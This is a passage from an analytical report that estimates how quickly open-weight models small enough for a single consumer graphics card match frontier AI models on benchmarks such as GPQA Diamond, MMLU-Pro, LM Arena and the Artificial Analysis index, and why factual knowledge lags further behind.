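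The two studies also differ in that Xiao and colleagues measured base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants or to reason at length, while Epoch AI measured finished models. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same size, built on Qwen2.5, scored 62. That gain shortened the lag considerably without changing the density of the base model. Gains of this kind probably explain much of the difference between the two studies in 2025, when small models were quickly acquiring a skill that frontier models had only just developed.

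Some developers include material resembling the tests in their training text, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge inflates the density figures. The method also can't assign an equivalent size to very good models, because a reference model trained on a trillion tokens can't bring its loss below b / D^β, however large it is. Factual knowledge does not seem to follow the trend.

There is also little reason to expect a constant rate. On one of the five tests, density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT than before. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth to more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. According to Epoch AI, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Under the refitted DeepMind formula, each further tenfold increase helps less, so this source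 of growth should weaken.

The study also combines density with cheaper chips and concludes that the effective size of the largest model a fixed-price chip can run doubles every 88 days. This estimate is too optimistic for gaming cards because it relies on growth in computing power, while gaming cards are limited by memory, which has grown far more slowly.

The finding that compressed models are often less dense than their originals comes from only a few cases. Xiao and colleagues looked at small Llama models made by pruning and distilling Llama-3.1-8B, and at Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, which Google distilled from Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspect developers did not train the others for long enough.

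This result is consistent with the experiments in which distillation worked so well, because DeepSeek and Qwen compared a distilled model with another model of the same size, while Xiao and colleagues compared it with its larger parent. A distilled 2B model can be better than any other 2B model its developer could have trained and still have less capability per parameter than its 27B teacher. The comparison at equal size is the one that matters to the owner of a gaming card.

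### Open-weight models of any size

Many articles about local models quote a shorter lag of three or four months, which is for the best open-weight models of any size. Most of those models are too large to fit on any gaming card.

| Published | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Several benchmarks | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
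| May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The two rows on public and private benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models*, and the others from Epoch AI.

A model that runs on a gaming card must have open weights, so it can't match the frontier sooner than the best open-weight model does on the same test and under the same rule. The consumer lag is therefore at least as long as the open-weight lag, and it can be much longer. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, according to Epoch AI, so the open-weight lag was zero. But the model takes up about 243 GB at 4 bits, far more than an RTX 4090 can hold.

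The short ECI lags also depend on a lenient definition of a match. For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as a match if its score was not significantly lower than the frontier model's. DeepSeek-V2 therefore matched GPT-4 with 125 points against 126. For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January through May with earlier frontier models, and accepted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of bootstrap samples. Requiring a higher score outright raised the average lag from four months to six.

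The stricter figure agrees better with the gap in points. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the frontier advances 8 points in nearly seven months. The four-month lag for large open-weight models is based on an easier test, which matters when comparing it with the seven-month lag for small ones.

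Epoch AI describes the gap in 2026 as slightly larger than before. The change from three months to four is weak evidence for this, because four months is well within the earlier interval and the averaging method also changed. *How far behind are open models* offers somewhat better evidence. It reports that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks.

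That analysis sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. It has about 110 such measurements from 17 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which to include, and the human authors overruled some of its decisions.

The most important result for gaming cards is that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Some of the difference may come from how the models are tested. To keep private questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. But the authors suspect that the gap on real work is even larger.

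Epoch AI's study of gaming cards used two public benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. If small models benefit from public questions as much as large open-weight ones do, the lag would be about 13 months instead of 7.4. This adjustment is rough because it comes from a different set of models. But the result is close to the 12.4 months measured on LM Arena, where developers can't train on the questions in advance, which gives the longer lag some support.

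The lag can differ between skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the gap in these skills as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. These skills should take longer to reach a gaming card, since GLM-5.3's predecessor has 753 billion parameters, but none of these studies measures how long.

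### Falling costs and a moving frontier

Estimates of how quickly training computation falls are also a weak measure of the lag, because they don't measure memory. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This makes it easier for more companies to train good models, but it doesn't necessarily make the models smaller.

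Prices have fallen faster. Xiao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, a better model, cost $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop, or a halving about every 2.6 months. Epoch AI more cautiously reports that the price of equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But a model's price can fall sharply while it remains far too large for one consumer card, because a hosting company can spread the model over many cards and serve many customers at once.

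Rising efficiency benefits large models as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets everyone achieve more with the resources they already have. The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and can keep their lead even as older capabilities spread.

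We can apply this to gaming cards with a simple formula:

lag = T × log₂(K)

T is the time density takes to double, and K is how many times larger the frontier model is than the best model for the card, after adjusting for any difference in density. A new training method that improves both models equally leaves K unchanged, so the lag stays the same. The lag would shorten only if density doubled faster, which would lower T, or if the difference in size shrank.

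The difference in size between frontier models and those that fit on a gaming card has been growing. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had about a trillion parameters in September 2025, and Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, while the best gaming card still has 32 GB. With a doubling time of 3.3 months, that increase alone would add about four months to the lag. Better teacher models or better training of small models could offset it, and the formula ignores the difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models. Still, the lag could lengthen even if small models keep improving at the same rate.

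## The record of individual models, 2020 to 2026

This section takes frontier models one at a time, because trend lines can't show how many had a match on a gaming card within a year. For each frontier model's score on a given measure, we look for the first open-weight model that scored at least as high on the same version of that measure and fits, at 4 bits, on the best consumer card of its day. We then count the cases in which the open-weight model came out no more than a year after the frontier model.

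In the counts that follow, a model is "frontier" on a measure if it had the highest score in the data when it came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record on science questions in June 2024 but did not top the LM Arena vote, so it counts only on the first measure. The size limits for one consumer card are Epoch AI's: 28B parameters until the RTX 5090 came out in January 2025, and 40B since then.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

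OpenAI presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. The first small model with a good claim to match it, Meta's LLaMA-13B, came about 33 months later, in February 2023. Meta reported that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most of the tests the two had in common. Quantized to 4 bits, LLaMA-13B takes up about 8 GB.

I give this case very little weight because, for most of those 33 months, few companies trained large language models, and hardly any of them published the weights of a good small model.

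The lag for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022, is harder to determine because OpenAI released several versions of the model and Epoch AI's data on gaming cards start with GPT-4. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the test of science questions, in April 2024. If GPT-4 was at least as good as GPT-3.5 on that test, the lag for GPT-3.5 was at most 17 months and may have been much shorter. Neither model is included in the counts.

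### Seventeen frontier models from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI published the scores, sizes and release dates used in its study, so each lag can be calculated separately. Seventeen closed models held the record on at least one of the four measures. The table gives each lag in months. "Open" means that no small model had matched the score when the data ended in early August 2025. A dash means that the model set no record on that measure or has no score.

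| Frontier model | LM Arena | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 12.4 | 10.3 | – | – |
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | – | 11.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) | 16.0 | 13.2 | – | – |
| Claude 2.1 (November 2023) | – | – | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 12.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 10.0 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
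| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 5.7 | 8.5 | – |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | – | 5.0 | – | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 9.2 | – | 6.2 | – |
| o1 (December 2024) | open | open | open | 7.8 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | – | open | – | open |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | – | open | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | open | open | open | open |
| o3 (April 2025) | – | – | – | open |
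| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | – | – | open | – |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | – | open | – | open |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | open | – | – | open |

All seventeen were closed when they came out, so on the same-model reading the count is zero.

On the same-score reading, 20 of the 24 completed lags are under a year. Three of the four longer lags are on LM Arena. The same frontier model can be matched within a year on one measure but not on another. Small models matched Claude 3 Opus after 9.4 months on three measures and after 12.2 months on LM Arena. They matched GPT-4 on science questions after 10.3 months, but LM Arena voters preferred GPT-4 to every small model for two months longer.

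The lags on GPQA Diamond shortened steadily during 2024, from over 13 months for GPT-4 Preview to 5 months for o1-mini, but the next model, o1, was still unmatched after eight months. It was OpenAI's first full reasoning model and scored 75, far above o1-mini's 62, so small models needed time to catch up.

The 24 lags are not 24 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only nine small models:

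| Small model | Released | Parameters | First to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium (Microsoft) | 23 April 2024 | 14B | GPT-4 on GPQA; Claude 2 and 2.1 on MMLU-Pro and the index |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 24 June 2024 | 27B | GPT-4 on LM Arena; Claude 2 on GPQA |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 12 December 2024 | 15B | GPT-4 Preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA; Claude 3 Opus on everything except LM Arena |
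| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22 January 2025 | 15B | GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and the index |
| s1.1-32B (Stanford and others) | 11 February 2025 | 33B | o1-mini on GPQA |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 6 March 2025 | 33B | GPT-4 Preview and Claude 3 Opus on LM Arena; Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU-Pro; o1-mini on the index |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 12 March 2025 | 27B | GPT-4o on LM Arena |
| Qwen3 14B | 29 April 2025 | 15B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) on MMLU-Pro |
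| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | 29 July 2025 | 31B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) on LM Arena; o1 on the index |

Phi-4 alone accounts for six lags. If Microsoft had finished it three months later, some of those lags would have been longer, though in several cases a strong model from another developer would have limited the increase.

Phi-4 also shows how much "matching" a frontier model depends on the test. With 15 billion parameters, it scored 57.5 on GPQA Diamond, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54, but on LM Arena it had 1,258 points, 17 fewer than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its training text was largely synthetic, which may suit exam questions better than conversation.

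### What the 28B limit changes

Several strong 32B models came out before the RTX 5090 did. By Epoch AI's limit they were too large for an RTX 4090, although Qwen2.5 32B does fit on that card with a short text. Admitting these models shortens the lag for five frontier models:

| Frontier model and measure | First match under 28B | Lag | First match if 32B models count | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
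| GPT-4 Preview, GPQA | Phi-4 | 13.2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 10.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and index | Phi-4 | 9.4 | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, index | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 8.3 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, GPQA | Phi-4 | 7.0 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), GPQA | Phi-4 | 5.7 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 5.3 |
| o1-mini, GPQA | s1.1-32B | 5.0 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.3 |

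Claude 3 Opus gains nearly three months, but it had a match within the year anyway. The only result that changes is that of GPT-4 Preview on GPQA Diamond, the one failure on that measure.

I think this case should count as a match. Qwen2.5 32B answers science questions without a long chain of reasoning, so 8,000 tokens of context is enough. The argument is weaker for QwQ-32B-Preview and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which are reasoning models and need a larger cache, but the match doesn't depend on them. For consistency, the counts below keep the 28B limit and leave GPT-4 Preview unmatched. Readers who prefer the looser limit can count it as matched.

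### Cases that days decide

Small models did worst on LM Arena, where they matched the frontier model within a year in two of five completed cases. Two of the three failures were narrow: Gemma 2 27B passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ten days after the one-year deadline, and QwQ-32B passed Claude 3 Opus less than a week late. If the deadline were two weeks later, four of the five cases would count as matches.

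DeepSeek's distilled 32B model came out in January 2025, within a year of Claude 3 Opus, but has no LM Arena score in Epoch AI's data. If LM Arena voters would have rated it close to QwQ-32B, Claude 3 Opus was matched within a year. The GPT-4 in the data, however, is an update to the original model, which Epoch AI dates to March 2023. The lag from that original release to Gemma 2 27B is 15 months, which is no longer close to one year.

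On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 2 27B narrowly matched Claude 2 within a year, scoring 36 points to 35 with 17 days to spare. The test has 198 questions, so one point is about two questions, and rerunning either model might well have reversed the order. The next model within the size limit to score above 35 was Mistral Small 2 in September 2024, over 14 months after Claude 2.

o1 also went unmatched on GPQA Diamond by one point. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 in July 2025, against 75 for o1. Counting a one-point difference as a tie would give a lag of 7.3 months. EXAONE 4.0 was also one point short of o1 on the Artificial Analysis index, with 51 against 52, but Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 scored 53 on that index two weeks later.

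### The open cases on GPQA Diamond

Seven of the seventeen models came out in 2025, and more recent scores settle some cases that Epoch AI's data leave open. GPQA Diamond is the easiest measure to extend because its questions stay the same. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports a score of 86% for Qwen3.5 27B, and LLM Stats' *Claude Opus 4.5 vs Qwen3.5-27B Comparison* (2026) gives the model's release date as 24 February 2026. Artificial Analysis lists it at 27.8 billion parameters, which is within even the smaller limit. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* reports that its weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence.

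These figures give only the longest possible lag, because another small model may have reached the same score between August 2025 and February 2026.

| Frontier model | GPQA Diamond | Longest possible lag | Match within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 75 | 14.7 months | Unclear |
| o3-mini (high) | 77 | 12.8 months | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 | 12.0 months | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 11.0 months | Yes |
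| o3 | 83 | 10.3 months | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 6.6 months | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 87 | 13.2 months | Unclear |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet qualifies exactly one year after its release. Neither o3 nor GPT-5 set a record on this test, so the count for it leaves them out, though they are better known than some models that did.

Grok 4 is another near miss. Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each scored one point below it. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* gives the second model's score as 86.0, from Alibaba's own results. Qwen3.8 27B passed Grok 4 in August 2026 with 89.2, also Alibaba's own figure, about five weeks after the first anniversary of Grok 4's release. Qwen3.6 27B, released in April, may have passed it earlier.

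### GPT-5 at three effort settings

The Artificial Analysis index is harder to extend, because two models can be validly compared only if their scores come from the same version of the index. The April 2026 version allows comparisons with GPT-5, but only at its lower reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis pairs Qwen3.5 27B with GPT-5 at medium effort, where both score 42, and Google's Gemma 4 31B with GPT-5 at low effort, where both score 39.

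The second pairing doesn't count as a lag under the counting rule because Gemma 4 31B came out on 2 April 2026, five weeks after Qwen3.5 27B had scored higher than GPT-5 at low effort. Qwen3.5 27B was therefore first in both cases, 6.6 months after GPT-5. Earlier models of this class in the same comparison scored much lower, with GLM-4.7-Flash at 30 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B at about 24.

GPT-5 set its record at high reasoning effort, and a user who paid for the best version in August 2025 got a model that scored above 42. Counting matches with its low and medium settings as two successes would also count one model twice. I would treat GPT-5 as a single case and ask when a small model matched it at high effort.

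Qwen3.8 27B had very probably matched GPT-5 by August 2026, when it scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was only a few points behind Qwen3.8 Max that month, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max vs. GPT-5.1 (high)* puts Max 16 points ahead of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is slightly later than GPT-5 and almost level with it on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

It is unclear whether this happened within a year. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B on 14 August 2026, a week too late. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba published the weights within a week of 2 August, which could put the release before or after the anniversary.

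Qwen3.6 27B may already have matched GPT-5 at high effort in April 2026, in which case the lag is about eight and a half months and doesn't depend on Qwen3.8 27B. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists a score of 38 for Qwen3.6 27B on version 4.1.1 of the index. GPT-5 would probably score within a few points of that, above or below. GPT-5's lag is therefore 6.6 months at medium effort and either about eight and a half or twelve months at high effort.

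### Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and their contemporaries

Direct comparisons on one version are scarce for most frontier models of the following winter. One exists for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released on 17 February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives Qwen 52 and Sonnet 48, for a lag of 5.8 months. But Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, and Sonnet 4.6 was never a frontier model by the strict rule, because Claude Opus 4.6 had come out twelve days earlier with a higher ECI score.

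Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6* lists the index score of that model as "N/A", so we have to estimate it. The ECI can serve as a bridge. Sonnet 4.6 has 153.4 on the ECI and 48 on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Opus 4.8 has 158.3 on the ECI, and The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports 56 for it, on what appears to be a slightly earlier version of the index. That works out at about 1.6 index points for each ECI point:

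| Frontier model | Released | ECI | Estimated index score | Lag if Qwen3.8 27B (52) was first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 42 | 12.2 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 48 | 8.8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.6 | 42 | 8.6 months |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | 49 | 8.1 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 52 | 6.2 months |

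The estimates are crude and could well be off by six points. GLM-5.2 has a lower ECI than Sonnet 4.6, so the same method would give GLM-5.2 a score of 47, but Willison reports 53.

Claude Opus 4.5 scores far enough below 52 that such an error would not change the result, so I would count it as matched within nine months. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 probably were too. Opus 4.6 is a toss-up, and Qwen's published head-to-head results, in which the small model won five and lost four, don't settle the question. The one-year window for matching Opus 4.6 ends on 5 February 2027. If it was matched in August, that took only 6.2 months, about as fast as for any flagship in the record.

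Neither Gemma 4 31B nor Muse Glimmer was the first to match any frontier model on the index. Gemma came second to Qwen3.5 27B, and Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026, scored slightly below the older Qwen3.6 27B. They matter mainly as substitutes for the Qwen models. Without any Qwen models, the first match for GPT-5 at low effort would have been Gemma, after 7.8 months instead of 6.6, and a match for GPT-5 at medium effort would also have taken longer.

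Since January 2025, the record has depended heavily on one developer, Alibaba. Every first match since then has come from a Qwen model or a model that someone else built on one, except for GPT-4o on LM Arena, which Gemma 3 27B matched first. In 2024 the matches had come from Microsoft and Google, and that changed within weeks. If Alibaba had kept its small models private, most of the recent matches would not have happened.

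Developers also tend to compare their small models with mid-range rivals. For Qwen3.5, The Decoder lists GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that Alibaba claimed to match or beat. GPT-5 mini scores 145.8 on the ECI, four points below GPT-5. Such claims can be true without showing that a small model matches the frontier, so counting announcements would overstate the base rate.

### Matches that later scores undo

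Qwen3.8 27B had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, but Artificial Analysis reports that Luna is three points ahead on version 4.3.2 of the index. This doesn't change the count, because Luna was not a frontier model. However, a match that does count could be lost in the same way. Qwen3.8 27B led Sonnet 4.6 by four points, only one more than it later lost against Luna.

The counting rule is lenient because it accepts a match on any benchmark version for which both models have scores. A stricter rule would require the small model to keep its lead on the next version, with tests that its developer had not seen. Most of the lags in this record have not been tested this way.

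A model's measured lag can change even when the set of tests does not. On the ECI, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first matched by Qwen 3.5 Flash, after eleven months, until Epoch AI lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's score from 144.9 to 144.1 in a later table. If Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 144.6, its first match became Qwen 3.6 Flash, with 144.8 in April 2026. In that case, a revision of less than one point lengthened the lag to about 13 months, past the one-year threshold.

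On the same table, o3 scores 147.1, which neither Flash model had reached by o3's first anniversary in April 2026. It is unclear whether any model that runs on one consumer card matched o3 within the year, because the table has no score for Gemma 4 31B, and the stronger Qwen3.5 27B beat o3 on GPQA Diamond.

### The release of Qwen4-35B-A3B

The newest small model in the record is Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's 4 December article, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), confirms that Alibaba released the model's weights, as do two Chinese reports from the same day. 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) adds that the weights are on Hugging Face and ModelScope under the Apache 2.0 licence and that a quantised version runs on a single consumer card.

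At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 25 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). That is five points more than Qwen3.8 27B and the best result of any model under 150 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4 and GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher, at 26 and 28.

Its size is less clear than its name suggests. *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026) gives 35 billion main parameters plus a lookup table of another 20.5 billion, about 56 billion in total. The figures need checking because the source is a blog written by an AI agent, though it attributes them to the Qwen team's release post. At 0.6 bytes per parameter, the main part takes 19.6 GiB and the table another 11.5 GiB. Together they would nearly fill a 32 GB card, leaving too little room for cache and overhead.

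The obvious remedy is to keep the table in the computer's main memory. Unlike ordinary offloading, this should slow the model only slightly, because it reads just 16 rows of the table per token. The 18 GB of memory mentioned in 智东西's headline is plausible for the main part alone. The model still doesn't fit on one card under a strict reading of the rule, but for practical purposes it probably does, so I would count it with a note.

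The question has no practical effect yet, because Qwen4-35B-A3B has not matched a frontier model on a version of the index where both have scores. It may well have passed Claude Opus 4.6, since Qwen3.8 27B was about level with that model and Qwen4-35B-A3B is clearly better than Qwen3.8 27B on the current index. That match would have taken ten months, which is still within a year.

### Frontier models still waiting for a match

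The strongest models of 2026 are all censored cases less than a year old.

| Frontier model | Released | Age in early December 2026 | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 8 months | Stronger than Opus 4.6, which small models had barely reached by August |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 6 months | Ahead of Qwen3.8 27B in August, 56 to 52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 4 months | Ahead of Qwen3.8 27B in August, 63 to 52 |
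| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3 months | Qwen4-35B-A3B trails even GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2 months | Successor to Opus 5 |

Opus 4.8 is the closest to a match, but its comparison mixes two versions, so the true gap in August was probably slightly more than four points.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in Luna's family, belongs in the same group. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Sol* scores Sol at 47 and Qwen3.8 27B at 34 on version 4.3.2.

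Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists the February Qwen model at 30 and Opus 5 at 63. Qwen3.8 27B cut that 33-point gap to 11 in under six months, though part of the gain reflects the difference between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one. At a similar pace, a small model would match Opus 5 before July 2027. However, the next model may not improve as much, and Qwen3.6 27B scored only 38.

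### The share matched within a year

We could divide the matches in the main table by all the completed lags, which gives 20 out of 24. That would be too favourable. When Epoch AI's data ended, a frontier model from late 2024 could already appear as a success but could not yet appear as a failure, since it was less than a year old. The fair count for that date includes only frontier models that had reached their first anniversary:

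| Measure | Frontier models at least a year old in August 2025 | Matched within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 4 | 4 | 100% |

On LM Arena, GPT-4 missed the one-year cutoff by ten days and Claude 3 Opus missed it by less than a week. Counting both would raise the share from 25% to 75%. On GPQA Diamond, the share is 100% if Qwen2.5 32B counts as fitting on an RTX 4090. It would be 67% if Gemma 2 27B had answered one or two more questions wrong and fallen behind Claude 2.

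All 17 frontier models are now more than a year old, so every case has an answer in principle, but not all of the answers are available. The next table shows how much can be determined from the later scores. The "probable" cases on the index are Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, because all three have lower ECI scores than GPT-5, and Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort before any of the three was a year old.

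| Measure | Record-setting models | Matched within a year | Probable | Matched too late | Undecided | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 25–63% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67–92% |
| MMLU-Pro | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 67–100% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 55–100% |

The lower end of each range counts every probable and undecided case as a failure, which is too harsh, especially for the index. If the three probable cases count as matches, the index's range is 82% to 100%, and the true figure within it depends on the two undecided models, GPT-5 at high effort and o3-mini.

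From these counts, about 85% seems a reasonable estimate of the share of models matched within a year on the three measures based on test questions. On LM Arena the share is closer to half, and even that is high unless many of the undecided models were matched within a year. Among models already matched, the median lag is also longer on LM Arena, at 12.2 months, compared with 8 to 9.4 months on the other three measures. Those three medians are somewhat longer than Epoch AI's fitted averages for the same tests.

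## Tests on which small models stay further behind

The estimate that small models match about 85% of frontier models within a year depends heavily on two tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Reasoning raises scores on both, and developers have become very good at training small models to reason. Small models are further behind on rare facts, newer and stricter tests, and some long tasks, by varying amounts.

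### Facts a small model can't store

The gap in factual knowledge is probably the slowest to close. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is meant to test only facts that a model must have stored, because nobody could work them out. Its 1,400 questions cover facts such as when a museum or a sports club was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Of the questions, 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 are about researchers.

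Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity, with 200 in each, by trying them on six models of increasing strength. Level 3 contains questions that a 32B model answered correctly and a 7B model did not. Level 7 contains those that all six got wrong. A model's score is its average across the seven levels, and refusals and wrong answers both count as zero.

For 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores lie close to a straight line:

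score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of parameters in billions, and the 24.2 follows from Li's published size estimates. The line explains 91% of the variation in scores. It gives a 27B model 47% and a trillion-parameter model 72%, a gap of 25 points. Li also fitted a line to each level, which shows where the gap comes from:

| Level | First model to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size | Gap between 27B and a trillion |
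|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.2 | 11 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 23 |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 27.5 | 43 |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | 29.7 | 47 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22.4 | 35 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7 | 12 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 | 3 |

The straight lines overstate the gap on the two easiest levels, where large models answer nearly every question. On the hardest levels the gap is small because the trillion-parameter model can't answer the questions either.

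For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do. A model like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B should therefore score roughly the same as a dense 35B model on tests of knowledge.

Li explains the pattern by how much information a parameter can hold. One earlier study estimated about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and another estimated about 3.6. At those rates, a 27B model can hold 54 to 97 billion bits, or about 7 to 12 GB, while a trillion-parameter model can hold 250 to 450 GB, about 37 times as much. Recording a founding year that could be any of about 500 years takes about 9 bits, and no training method can reduce that. Reasoning is different because one general method can solve many problems.

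A model with 37 times the capacity scores only 25 points higher because some facts appear far more often than others. Both models learn the common facts, and the larger model uses its extra capacity to store facts that few texts mention. Heavy compression reduces capacity further. The 1-bit version of Bonsai uses 1.125 bits per weight, so it can't store 2 bits of knowledge per weight.

### Almost no progress at a given size

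If factual knowledge followed the density trend, scores at a fixed model size would rise by about 0.0129 a month on Li's scale, where 1 is a perfect score, or about 15 percentage points a year. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding the release date to the formula. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month (95% interval −0.0004 to +0.0033), or less than 2 points a year.

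If 27B models gained 1.29 points a month, they would close the 25-point gap in 19 months. At their measured rate, they would need 16 years. Even at the top of the interval they would need more than six years, and the interval also includes no progress. Three years of data are too little to support a 16-year forecast, but a match within a year looks very unlikely.

Li also collected developers' published scores on other tests and estimated how fast those rise when size stays the same:

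| Test | Models | Points gained per year at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 10 |
| MMLU (an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro) | 30 | 7 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.4 |

Much of the record comes from the two tests on which small models improve fastest. SimpleQA is useful confirmation because Li didn't write it, but ten models is a small sample.

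Li's study has serious weaknesses. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), an independent rerun of the first version, flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong, in some cases because several researchers share a name. It also found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that the paper was premature. The current version drops 89 faulty questions and no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, so the zeroing no longer matters.

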